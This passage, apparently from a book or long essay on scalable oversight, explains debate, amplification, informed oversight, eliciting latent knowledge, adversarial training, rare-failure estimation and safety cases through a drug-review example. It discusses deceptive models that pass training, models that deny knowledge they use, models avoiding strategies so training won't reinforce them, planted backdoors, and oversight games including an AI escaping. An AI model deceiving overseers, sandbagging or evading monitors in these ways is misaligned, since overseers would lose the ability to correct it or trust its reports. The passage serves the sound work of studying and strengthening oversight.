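3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover then splits that subclaim in the same way, and so on until the pieces are small enough for a person to judge.

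At each level, the prover gains or loses in proportion to the difference between the estimator's earlier probability for a claim and the probability that the new estimates imply. She gains if she named the direction of the difference correctly and loses if she named the wrong one. At the last step, a person's judgement replaces the new estimates.

Suppose the prover hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither AI knows which it is. The estimator says that each is 90% likely to be true and that exactly one is false. The main claim, which needs all ten, is therefore certainly false. To profit, the prover has to show that some 90% is wrong. If she picks a subclaim at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false, if later rounds reveal the truth. On average she gets

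0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

In the older form of debate, nine out of ten guesses by her opponent would have missed the flaw, and she would have won.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works in general. For any strategy the prover adopts, there is an estimator whose probabilities she can't, on average, distinguish from the truth, and it needs only moderately more computation than she does. How much more depends on the number of subclaims, q, because the bound contains a factor of 2³ᑫ. That factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so each claim has to be split into only a few. The proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists, and constructing it requires the correct answers, so in practice training would have to find it some other way.

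An honest prover must also be able to win, which requires her argument to be stable. Let ε be the largest probability that any one subanswer is wrong. A split is ρ-stable if the main answer then changes with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose 8 of 12 studies do. Overturning two of those eight leaves 6 of 12, which is not a majority. If the two are picked at random, each of the eight has a 1/4 chance of being overturned, so ε = 1/4, but the main answer changes every time. So ρ = 1/(1/4) = 4.

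Suppose a proof has 12 necessary steps and exactly one is wrong. If each step has a one-in-12 chance of being the wrong one, ρ = 12, because the proof always fails. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels. With three levels, ρᵈ is 64 for the studies and 1,728 for the proof.

If an argument isn't stable enough, the prover can't expect to win with it, even when it is correct. Stability therefore affects how useful the method is, but a false argument doesn't become safe for the prover because it is unstable. (The July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem, which came from the way an earlier version had defined stability.)

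The method also requires the prover to know the answers to the subquestions in her own argument, and the person at the end to judge correctly. Irving acknowledged in a discussion of the work that a systematic human bias could defeat the method, and that the estimator must know roughly what the prover knows. A much stronger prover could build arguments that the estimator can't handle. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. It gives AIs a reason to answer honestly during training, but doesn't ensure that the judge will be right about this drug.

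Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the work, Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but thought it should hardly change anyone's view of the problem. She pointed out that judges could always be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was accepting honest long arguments while rejecting dishonest ones, and the new method still rejects honest arguments that depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many real questions have stable arguments. They suggest that AIs could prove mathematical subclaims in a form that software can check, and use debate for evidence that is uncertain anyway.

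How much a mistake matters depends on how the drug regulator words her question. If she asks "Do most of the trials favour the drug?", the answer can still be right despite a few mistakes. But a single overlooked death makes the answer wrong if she asks "Is there no sign of serious harm anywhere in these 600 pages?" Safety claims often have this second form. The method would tend to reject such a claim even if it were true, which protects patients from a bad drug but gives the regulator little help in approving a good one.

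### Good parts, joined by a planner

A more optimistic proposal is to check the parts and rely on the whole to turn out well. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) calls this part-to-complete generalisation. The researchers want to train a highly capable planner to split tasks that are too hard for people. A second model, about as capable as a person and regularly retrained to follow people's current values, solves each part and judges the solution. The planner then combines the solutions. Its reward is the sum of the judgements on the parts, plus a score from a program that checks whether the final result is correct. The researchers hope the planner will learn the intention behind the judgements and apply it when combining the solutions, although nobody judges that step directly.

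Mai and colleagues illustrate the danger with an AI that books a restaurant for a group using three harmless parts: one asks a guest which restaurants they like, one finds a restaurant everybody likes, and one books a table. A good planner uses them in that order. A bad one books every restaurant any guest mentions and only then looks for one they all like. If six guests name four restaurants each, it makes 24 bookings for one dinner, even though every part does its job properly. If the final check is only whether the group has a table at a restaurant everyone likes, the bad plan also passes and earns at least as much reward as the good one.

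The paper reports no experiment, and Mai and colleagues say that how far this generalises is an open empirical question. They propose testing it on risky tasks that need expert knowledge, with non-experts giving feedback on the parts. They also argue that cheating would be difficult because a plan has to satisfy many separate judgements. Their own example counts against this, since the plan with 24 bookings satisfies every judgement.

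They suggest three ways to reduce the risk. One is to restrict how the planner joins the parts, for instance by forbidding it to put one repeated process inside another. That rules out the bad plan as they wrote it, but the planner could collect all the restaurants in one list and then book each one, which does the same damage without breaking the rule.

Another option is to keep the parts about as hard as a person can handle, because with simpler parts, more of the reasoning lies in how they fit together. This conflicts with security amplification, which favours the smallest possible questions. In a tree that reads one word at a time, nearly all the reasoning lies in how the answers fit together, so checking each worker would miss it.

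Their last suggestion is to have the human-level model judge a summary of the whole solution. The whole solution is at least the right thing to judge, but whether the model notices a fault depends on what the summary includes. "Found a restaurant that all six guests like and booked it" is true of both plans, while "made 24 bookings and needed one" would reveal the fault at once.

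## Training a faster model from the group without losing trust

Even if the regulator trusts the group of 1,111 workers as a whole, she can't use it for everyday work, because a rival system that answers in one call would need about a thousandth of the computation. Christiano told Yudkowsky that even a tenfold slowdown would make a method almost hopeless. A builder can therefore use the group only for training, and only rarely. If it judges one in every 1,111 of a model's answers, the judging takes about as much computation as producing all the answers.

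The regulator then relies on the trained model, so premise 3 of the induction, that distillation preserves trustworthiness, has to hold. Training adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs are right, but it doesn't determine how the model arrives at them. Christiano illustrates the danger with aliens who simulate human evolution to breed a mathematician. They remove some humans from the simulation, and these humans solve every problem they are given. The aliens can't tell from behaviour alone whether the humans are willing helpers or solve problems only because they think they will die otherwise, and would stop if they saw a way to escape. Similarly, a model trained by 1,111 well-meaning workers could acquire an aim that none of them had, as long as that aim led to the same answers during training.

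### Copying the group or seeking its approval

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compares two ways to train the model, M. In both, the group is a person who can consult M. Take the question "Did the drug harm patients' livers?" Under imitation training:

1. The person answers the question with M's help.
2. M answers it alone.
3. A program measures how far M's answer is from the group's and adjusts M to reduce the difference.

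Under approval training:

1. M answers the question alone.
2. The person, with M's help, reads the answer and scores it.
3. A program adjusts M to earn higher scores.

With unlimited data, time and model size, imitation would converge on HCH, a tree entirely of people. Approval training would converge on a different tree, in which people alternate with models that each try to win the approval of the part of the tree below them. Trusting that tree requires understanding what all those models would do for approval, which Hubinger considers much harder to guarantee.

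Approval training may still produce a more capable system, because people can often recognise a good idea that they would never have had, though they can also mistake a bad idea for a good one. The builder can correct the training if a bad idea fails as soon as somebody tries it, but if the failure takes years to appear, as a drug's side effects may, approval training will look better than it is. A builder could instead have the person score each answer by how closely it matches what they would have written before seeing it. Hubinger notes that this leads back to HCH, but it no longer rewards ideas better than the person's own.

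Imitation removes the incentive to impress anyone, but it can miss rare failures. A common loss for an imitator is −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the answer the group wrote. Suppose M matches the group except that once in 10,000 answers it writes something harmful. This adds only −log(0.9999) ≈ 0.0001 to its average loss, which would hardly affect training, but if M answered a million questions a day, it would write about 100 harmful answers daily.

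Reading the group's answers before training on them doesn't catch every problem either. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a language model that preferred owls write sequences of numbers, which never mentioned owls. They then trained a copy of the original model on these sequences, and it came to prefer owls too. The effect depended on both models starting from the same parameters, which is a natural choice in amplification because each round usually continues training the previous round's model.

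### A Rubik's Cube program with a radio

Yudkowsky found imitation attractive mainly because of what he called the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose a developer wants a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. She can run each candidate, check that it solves the cube, and reward the ones that need the fewest moves. But a program could pass while also switching the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends mobile-phone signals. She can easily check that a program does X (solves the cube), but it is much harder to check that nothing else, Y, influenced its design, because she would have to think of every possible Y.

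This gives careless developers an advantage, since they can reward X and start training at once. Careful developers have to solve extra problems first, and Yudkowsky thought problems of this kind could easily add two years to a project.

A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid the difficulty, because its outputs would have the same properties as that person's. Yudkowsky argued that whether an imperfect imitation would also avoid it depends on the kind of imperfection. If the model behaved exactly like Christiano with an IQ five points lower, the developer could be fairly confident that it wouldn't hide a transmitter in a program. But if the model was only good enough that nobody could tell it from a person, the developer would have no protection against a hidden transmitter or anything else that people can't detect. Today's language models are closer to the second case, since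 their writing often passes for a person's but their computation is quite different.

### Why perfect imitation asks too much

Yudkowsky also argued that imitating someone exactly is usually harder than outperforming them. A Go program can beat Shusaku, a famous nineteenth-century player, without being able to imitate his style well enough to fool a scholar. Most people are far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A machine that imitated a person perfectly would need all of that person's abilities as well as its own, so it would probably be more intelligent than any human. The builder would then need a dangerous machine before she could start making a safe one, and if she already knew how to make that machine imitate people faithfully, she might not need amplification.

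Lowering the standard weakens the guarantee. It seemed to Yudkowsky that a model would be powerful enough to deceive its developers even if it could only stand in for a person of below-average intelligence for one day and stay well-meaning as part of a strange bureaucracy.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. As Yudkowsky understood an earlier version of the plan, a developer would train a million varied predictors and consult a real person whenever their predictions differed, in the hope that at least one predictor was honest. Christiano accepted that needing a million times the resources would make the plan unworkable, and by 2018 he had also become pessimistic about versions that needed fewer.

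Christiano was willing to accept a model that imitated the group poorly, as long as it wasn't working towards a harmful end. Such a model would "mess up all over the place", but being less intelligent than the group wouldn't make it hostile. The group has to recognise when an output serves a harmful end, which requires informed oversight. The builder also has to prevent the model from behaving very badly on inputs not seen in training, which requires worst-case training. Christiano said that if somebody convinced him either was impossible, he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed.

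This plan is much more plausible than perfect imitation. But Yudkowsky's problem remains, because the group now has to detect any Y that matters, and the model may understand that Y better than the group does.

### What an overseer has to know

Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the problem for a strong agent B that oversees a weaker agent A. B cares about some quantity U, such as how useful a report is to the regulator. A produces an output y and receives a reward B(y). Ideally, A would maximise its reward by doing its best to maximise U. This works if B(y) is a good enough estimate of U(y) that A can't predict where B will go wrong.

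When B scores A's work to train A, B can be more intelligent than A and still reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose A has to write an original story and copies one from an obscure book. A has the source, but B would have to search every existing book to find it. If B scores the copy at 0.9 and A's best original story at 0.7, training will favour copying.

One of Christiano's proposals was to have A explain each action and reward it for informative explanations. Saunders pointed out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that this fails when a good explanation lowers the action's score too much. In the example, an honest explanation might reduce the copied story's score from 0.9 to 0.1. With a bonus of 0.3 for explaining, A would get only 0.4 in total, so it would score higher by saying nothing. The bonus would have to exceed 0.8 for A to score higher by admitting that it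 copied.

Another idea, proposed in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, is to make the penalty for a forbidden action inversely proportional to the probability that B detects it. If cheating gains 1 point and B catches one case in a thousand, any penalty above 999 points makes cheating unprofitable on average. But the model can learn only from penalties that occur during training. If B catches one case in a million, 100,000 acts of cheating would have only about a 10% chance of producing even one penalty. B must also never punish innocent actions, or such large penalties would dominate training.

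Christiano's preferred solution is to give the overseer access to the model's internal computation. The builder could train a second network that shares parameters with M and explains what M is doing, so that the group can use what M has learned. Whether this is enough depends on how much of M's knowledge the group can extract.

### Knowing at least as much as the model

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tried to define how much the group has to know. He called a group ascription universal if it is better informed than any computation C that is somewhat simpler than the group. The group's resources may grow with C, because no fixed group could be better informed than every possible computation.

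The definition needs a way to determine what the group and C each believe. Christiano takes the group's beliefs to be whatever it answers when asked. For C, he allows any reasonable method of inferring beliefs from behaviour. For example, if a chess program makes a certain move, an observer can assume that it is trying to win and infer that it expects the move to work. The group's answers have to be at least as good as the beliefs that any such method would attribute to C.

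He then compares the two from the viewpoint of an observer. Let E be the observer's expectations, E₁ the group's and E₂ those attributed to C. The group dominates C if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of expectations,

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

A regulator wants to know whether a drug harmed patients' livers. She learns that the group puts the probability of harm at 10%, while the trained model's internal computation seems to put it at 60%. If the group dominates the model, she should settle on 10%. If she reasonably moves to 30% because of the model's 60%, she thinks the model's computation reflects something the group has missed.

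If the group is universal, approval training becomes much easier to defend. Suppose the group rewards each action a with its estimate of U(a), and the model chooses a₁ over a₂ because a₁ has the higher reward. The group then expects a₁ to be better, and since the observer trusts the group over the model, she expects a₁ to be better too. The argument assumes that the model always chooses the action with the higher reward, which may not hold on unfamiliar inputs.

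Christiano gives an example of how a group could achieve this. Training selects a program because it predicted past answers well, and the program reasons from rules such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying." The group can check how well each rule explains the training data. Suppose the group initially gives this rule a 1% chance of being true, and the data are 1,000 times as likely if it is true as if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the odds rise from 1:99 to about 10:1, a probability of 91%. The group can then repeat the program's deductions and reach the same conclusions.

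The group's task is harder if the program predicts events in a room by simulating every atom. The program contains only positions and forces, though an observer might reasonably say that it has beliefs about Alice and Bob, who are in the room. The group has to find a "bridging" hypothesis about which atoms make up Alice and what their movements mean. Christiano hopes that this takes little more work than finding the simulation. He worries most about methods unlike any that people use, which training keeps only because they work.

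### What the definition leaves open

Christiano calls the definition preliminary and considers the idea of a "reasonable" way to infer beliefs its biggest source of vagueness. A reasonable method must not supply the knowledge itself. For example, it shouldn't credit a program that answers "yes" to every question with knowing that Fermat's last theorem is true. One critic objected that behaviour alone doesn't determine beliefs, because a mistaken chess player who wants to win can make the same moves as a skilled one who wants to lose. Christiano partly avoids this problem by requiring the group to do better than every reasonable interpretation instead of finding the correct one, but somebody still has to decide which interpretations are reasonable.

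The definition also depends on the observer. Christiano notes that engineers at Google might consider a system universal while a user who knows something they don't would disagree. An observer persuaded by a false argument could also trust a group that relies on it. Christiano replies that if a model plans to trick the group but we don't expect the plan to work, we no longer have that reason to expect harm, though harm is still possible.

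Adam Shimi, who wrote a detailed explanation of the idea, regards it mainly as an open problem and the formula as a first attempt. He at first dismissed a guarantee that depends on what people expect, but came to take it more seriously because the observer has to keep trusting the group whatever finite information she receives about the two sets of beliefs. He also noticed that the approach assumes every successful method has a reasonably simple explanation, which he believes but nobody has proved.

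In *nuances with ascription universality*, Hubinger identifies a gap in the definition that matters particularly for distillation. He imagines replacing a deceptive system with a table of the answers it would have given to every question. The table gives the same deceptive answers, but an inspector would find no hidden beliefs in it because it doesn't think. Distillation could produce something similar if a deceptive process shaped the model and the model only stored the results. The definition can cover this case by including the beliefs of whatever produced the model, but then a builder has to make the whole training process transparent as well as the finished model.

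### Safe overseers who know too little

Christiano doesn't expect a group to be universal unless each worker sees only a little at a time, which protects them from misleading messages. But people can use some of their knowledge only when they see a lot at once, and a group that can't use this knowledge may know less than the model it oversees.

A model trained on whole drug reports might learn that mild tiredness on page 40, itching on page 200 and dark urine on page 510 together suggest liver damage. A doctor who saw all three might recognise the pattern, but workers who each read a few words might not, even with access to the model's internal state, because the model may represent the pattern in thousands of numbers. The model could then recommend a report that leaves out the itching, and the group would not know why the omission made the drug look safer.

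Christiano addresses this problem by judging universality from the viewpoint of someone who knows as little as the workers. He compares this to learning that someone who knows little chemistry would expect an AI to produce good results. The AI might still cause an accident that any chemist would have foreseen, but he thinks learning this should be reassuring overall. He acknowledges that his approach may beg the question, since somebody has to decide whether this limited viewpoint is good enough.

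The comparison is more convincing for accidents than for approval training. Approval training reinforces whatever the reviewer overrates, so the model's mistakes would tend to concentrate in the areas where workers know least, whereas a reviewer's ignorance of chemistry doesn't cause chemical accidents.

### Getting a model to report what it knows

In 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of ARC restated the central difficulty as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show after each action. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The images would look normal, but the AI might know about the theft because it needs to model the whole vault to predict them.

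The owner could train a "reporter", a part of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" She has correct answers only for cases that people can judge. Two very different reporters would fit them equally well:

- T reports what the AI knows about the diamond.
- S predicts what a person would believe after seeing the images.

If D is the set of training answers, Bayes' theorem gives

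P(T | D) / P(S | D) = [P(T) / P(S)] × [P(D | T) / P(D | S)].

Both reporters predict D perfectly, so the last factor is 1, and the owner can't make T more likely relative to S by collecting more answers. The result depends on which reporter tends to emerge first in training, and S may have the advantage because it only needs to predict people.

Replacing the owner with an amplified group helps because the group can judge more cases correctly. If the group knew everything the AI knew, which is roughly what universality requires, S would give the same answers as T and the problem would disappear. Otherwise, the two reporters disagree on exactly the cases the group gets wrong. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many training methods, including ones that use AI to help the human judge, and described a way each could fail. They were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so their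 counterexamples don't show how often these methods would fail in practice.

Researchers have since made some progress on easier versions. In 2025, Cywiński and colleagues trained language models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model, for instance, wrote replies suited to a female user but claimed not to know the user's sex. Another model could often work out the secret by examining the first model's internal activity, or by writing the opening words of a reply and letting the first model continue. But the researchers had planted the secrets, so they could check every guess, and each secret was easy to put into words. A builder who needs to know what a model has learned about liver damage may have neither advantage.

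### Training for inputs that never came up

Even a fully informed overseer can judge only what happens during training. In episode 17 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2022), Daniel Ziegler divides the alignment problem into telling good actions from bad ones and avoiding catastrophes, a division he credits to Christiano. A model that behaves well on average could still do something irreversible on one unusual input.

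The obvious remedy is adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that make the model fail and the developer trains the model on them. The adversary will probably miss some of these inputs. Christiano supposes that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. An adversary that searches for a month would find 21 failures. If deploying the model amounts to a search a million times as long, it would reveal about 20 more.

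Some failures occur only on inputs that no realistic search could find. For example, a model might behave well until somebody finds the factors of RSA-2048, the 617-digit number used to illustrate obfuscated arguments. An adversary would have to factor the number to trigger the bad behaviour directly. In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary only has to describe the situation, for example "the model sees that RSA-2048 has been factored", and the overseer estimates from the model's internal computation how it would behave. The description must not include the bad behaviour, because no model could behave acceptably in a situation defined as one where it has just done something terrible.

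*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* aims for a model that always behaves "acceptably". This standard is deliberately low, so that meeting it doesn't make the model's ordinary work much harder. The model may give a poor translation or an inefficient plan as long as it never does anything catastrophic.

Hubinger considers two ways for the amplified group to enforce such a standard. It could inspect the model at intervals, but a model that had already become deceptive might hide this from the inspectors. Or the builder could include the inspection in the training signal to discourage deception from the start, but the model might then learn to pass the inspection without becoming safe. Christiano shares this concern and warns that repeated selection might remove the failures people can understand and leave those they can't. He thinks a developer who has doubts about her methods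 and finds one potentially catastrophic failure should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project instead of training the failure away and carrying on.

Hubinger suggests checking for something simpler than deception, such as myopia. A myopic model chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as how close it is to what the group would say, without considering the answer's later effects. It would have no reason to behave well during training in order to do harm afterward. Myopia might be easier to verify than the absence of every harmful plan, but verifying it still requires tools for finding out why a model chose an answer.

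Ziegler and colleagues tested ordinary adversarial training on a much smaller problem in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). They trained a filter to reject any continuation of a story in which someone is hurt, and people searched for injuries that it missed. With the help of a tool, these people took an average of 13 minutes to find one before adversarial training and 26 minutes afterwards. One reader pointed out that several doublings could add up to real safety, but that the first was probably the easiest. The experiment used models that are now old, and the people attacking the filter couldn't inspect its internal computation for failures. Even so, the filter was far from perfectly reliable, because people could defeat it in under half an hour on average.

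## Testing whether a finished system deserves trust

A regulator has to decide whether to rely on reviews produced by a finished system, which may be either the full tree of 1,111 workers or a single model trained from it. The system should be able to reach the right answer, rarely fail at random, be hard to mislead, and have no harmful aim that its parts lack. She needs different evidence for each requirement, and some of it is much easier to get than the rest.

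### Ability: non-experts supervise, experts check

The simplest test of ability uses old reports on drugs whose effects are now well known. But the model's training data may have included those effects, and the test covers only questions that somebody has already answered. The regulator wants help with questions she can't answer herself.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes "sandwiching" experiments, which researchers use to imitate this situation. A non-expert who can't do a task, or supervise a model on it without help, tries to supervise the model using the method under test. An expert who can judge the result reliably takes part only at the end. The method's score depends on how close the non-expert comes to what an expert supervisor would have achieved.

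Suppose non-experts judge 60% of old drug reports correctly on their own and 84% with a factored system, while experts judge 90% correctly. The system has closed 24 of the 30 points between non-experts and experts. The experimenter also has to test the system without a supervisor, because if it scores 84% alone, the supervision added nothing. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports both comparisons. People who chatted with an unreliable language model did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did unaided. This is encouraging because chatting is about the simplest method available, but the experiment didn't use a factored system.

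Sandwiching needs an expert who knows the right answer. Where no single expert does, several may still be able to rule answers out. A heart specialist might not know which organ a drug damaged, but can say that it wasn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate a system's accuracy from such partial labels. In the simplest case, each question has K possible answers, and an expert rules out one of the K − 1 wrong ones at random. If the experts rule out a share r of the system's answers, then

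accuracy = 1 − (K − 1)r.

With five organs and 5% of the answers ruled out, the system is right about 80% of the time. The formula assumes that the experts are right about what they rule out and that all wrong answers are equally hard to rule out.

### Random failures: three million clean trials

Suppose the system fails on each review with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of n reviews in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the regulator needs this probability to be at most 5%:

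(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The last step uses ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p. So n trials without a failure show that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Three hundred reviews without a failure show a rate below about 1%, and showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million. With one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. If the people checking the reviews notice only half of the failures, n reviews with no failures noticed show only that the rate is below about 6/n.

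Three million full reviews, each using 1,111 workers, would take 3.3 billion worker calls. Testing workers separately would take far fewer. Three million correct answers from single workers, with no errors, would show an error rate below one in a million per question, so the chance of any error among the 1,111 workers in a review would be at most about 0.11%. But this test would not detect failures that occur when every worker answers correctly, such as a list of subquestions that leaves out the liver.

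The bound also holds only for inputs like those in the test. If one report in ten million contains a phrase that always makes the system fail, three million randomly chosen reports would miss the phrase about 74% of the time, and the regulator would correctly conclude that failures are rare. But a dishonest company that discovered the phrase could put it in all of its reports, and the system would fail on every one. Even if the system had no failures on the 10⁸ random questions that Christiano wanted to search, that would bound the failure rate only for questions drawn in the same way. And if a trained model can tell a test from real use, a test without failures may only show how it behaves in tests.

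### Estimating failures that never appeared in testing

Some methods can estimate the rate of a failure that ordinary testing would probably never produce. A question that produced a good answer in a test can still have a small chance of producing a bad one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the question's elicitation probability, p. If the bad answer has a fixed wording, they can calculate p from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the answer to appear.

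Most of the risk usually comes from the few questions with the highest p. Jones and colleagues give each question the score ψ = −log(−log p). If S(ψ) is the share of questions that score above ψ, then among the highest scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

for some constants a and b. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In an invented example, the worst of 100 questions has a one-in-100-million chance of producing instructions for a poison, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The exponent has halved, from −8 to −4. If it keeps halving each time the number of questions grows tenfold, the worst of 10,000 questions will have a 1% chance and the worst of 100,000 about a 10% chance. A developer who saw no failure in 1,000 questions would therefore have good reason to expect trouble.

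Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low, which is the more dangerous error. They never forecast beyond a thousandfold increase in the number of questions. They also drew the test questions and the later questions from the same source, so the method doesn't cover an attacker who changes the questions after seeing the answers.

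Importance sampling is a different approach, which makes the failure common and then corrects for having done so. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, alter a model's parameters until it often produces the failure, then weight each failing answer by

(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the altered model).

If an answer has a one-in-a-billion chance under the original model and a 10% chance under the altered one, each appearance counts as 10⁻⁸ of a failure. It appears in a tenth of the samples, so the estimate is 10⁻⁹, which matches its probability under the original model. In one set of tests, on events with probabilities from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹, this method used on average less than 1/800 of the computation that plain sampling needs. The main danger is that the altered model learns to produce one kind of failure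 and rarely or never produces others, which makes the estimate too low.

The gains depend heavily on the method and the task. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and devote more of their samples to half-written answers that seem likely to end in a failure. On an event with a probability of about 10⁻⁵, their best version was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling, and the estimates varied from run to run by more than their average.

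Yang and Liu and their colleagues worked mostly with small models and with one fixed input at a time. All three methods need a program to recognise the failure, for example by a keyword or a classifier's score. A review that overlooks liver damage contains no such marker, so these methods suit single workers better than the whole tree. For example, a tester can take a withdrawal form that names a side effect and estimate how often a worker would report that it names none.

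### Misleading inputs: counting the attacker's hours

The regulator can measure how hard bad inputs are to find by hiring people to write reports that deceive the system and recording how long they take. If attackers succeed at a steady average rate, the reasoning behind 3/n also applies to time, so T hours without a success show, at 95% confidence, that the average time to a success is more than about T/3. For example, 300 hours without a success would show that attackers of this kind need more than about 100 hours on average. Attackers needed less than half an hour on average to defeat Ziegler and colleagues' filter.

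The result applies to attackers with the same skill, tools and knowledge of the system. A newly published technique can make it worthless in a day, and even without one, success rates may change as attackers learn. Jones and colleagues point out that automated searches can turn up failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss common ones by searching in the wrong place.

### Harmful aims: planting faults for the overseer to find

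The regulator can't count failures of the whole system that nobody recognises, but it can plant faults and count how many the overseers catch. For example, a tester rewrites one worker's instructions so that, instead of assessing safety, the worker answers "Which of these deaths could have another cause?" The overseers then try to find the fault without knowing which reviews the tester has changed. If they catch all of 60 planted faults, they probably miss fewer than 5% of faults of this kind. The tester should also include faults that arise from combining harmless steps, and obfuscated arguments, whose flaw even their author can't locate. But a system with an aim of its own might hide that aim in a way that no tester has thought of.

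Overseers who pass this test may fail it when the system becomes more capable. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how this depends on the difference in ability. They had language models play games in which one model, the Guard, tries to stop another, the Houdini, from getting away with something. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which a Guard rated E_G beats a Houdini rated E_H with probability

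1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Each model also has a general rating, which comes from people's votes on chatbots' answers. Skill at a game needn't rise at the same pace as general ability, so the researchers fitted a line for each role in each game. They used these lines to predict how often oversight would succeed against a Houdini 400 points above the first Guard in general ability:

| Game | The Guard's task | Predicted success |
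|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden culprit in a group discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The figure for debate looks best only because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, while random play rarely wins the other games.

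These predictions allow for oversight in stages, where each Guard checks a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the next Guard. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. Suppose Guards and Houdinis of equal general ability are equally good at a game, and both gain one point in the game for each general point. A Guard then beats a Houdini 400 points stronger 1/11 ≈ 9% of the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each check succeeds 24% of the time and both succeed 6% of the time. If the game instead favours Guards by 400 points at equal ability, one step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps about 58%. Smaller steps therefore help only if checking is easier than cheating at equal ability. This condition matters for the induction behind amplification, which relies on many small steps.

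The results don't transfer directly to a factored system. Engels and colleagues' Guards worked without a tree, and amplification is supposed to raise the overseer's rating, though nobody has measured by how much in games like these. The games are also simple, and the Houdinis cheated because they were instructed to. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis won more often mainly because they wrote more working backdoors, which were no harder to spot than those of weaker Houdinis.

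### Making a safety case

Tests alone can rarely establish the low failure rates that dangerous technologies require. Engels and colleagues cite the American standard for nuclear reactors of less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation. By the 3/n rule, confirming that rate would take 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, so an operator can't confirm it for a new design just by running the reactor. Someone has to combine evidence about the parts into an argument about the whole system.

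A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides one main claim into smaller and smaller claims until each rests on evidence. It also lists "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine the evidence. Like Harth's explanations, it can fail because the smaller claims don't together establish the main one.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, wrote one for an imagined AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Developers train the agent through debate to answer honestly. The sketch, which comes mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, rests on four claims:

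1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in only a small share of cases.
3. Its error rate stays low in use, because developers keep training it.
4. The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

Claim 2 is closest to factored cognition. Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare them with those of M, a computation that develops every argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge every path. M is nearly the same as a complete factored tree, and it would take too much computation to run. M's answers have to be true. This requires, as it would in a factored system, that arguing step by step leads to the truth, that the judges have no large systematic bias, and that small errors don't overturn the conclusion.

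The sketch lists good reasons for doubt. People know some truths only from experience with many examples, and nobody can argue for them step by step. A false claim may also pass because a word changes its meaning between subclaims. If "serious" means "fatal" in one branch of the drug review and "needing hospital treatment" in another, every worker can be right and the conclusion still wrong. Buhl and colleagues leave a blank where the evidence that small errors don't matter should go.

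The regulator could already support some premises. Software can guarantee that the system only returns a report and can't contact anyone. Reviewers can study the split if people wrote it, and records show which questions the workers asked. Tests on forms with known answers can bound the workers' error rates. She could also test the judgement of the people involved on old cases, though Buhl and colleagues warn that good results on checkable questions may not carry over to questions whose answers can't be checked.

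She couldn't support the claim that the tree reaches the truth on open-ended safety questions, given how often Ought's judges failed to notice missing evidence. She also couldn't support Claim 1 for any system with trained workers. It requires evidence that a model didn't avoid trying certain strategies so that training wouldn't reinforce them, and Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get robust evidence of this.

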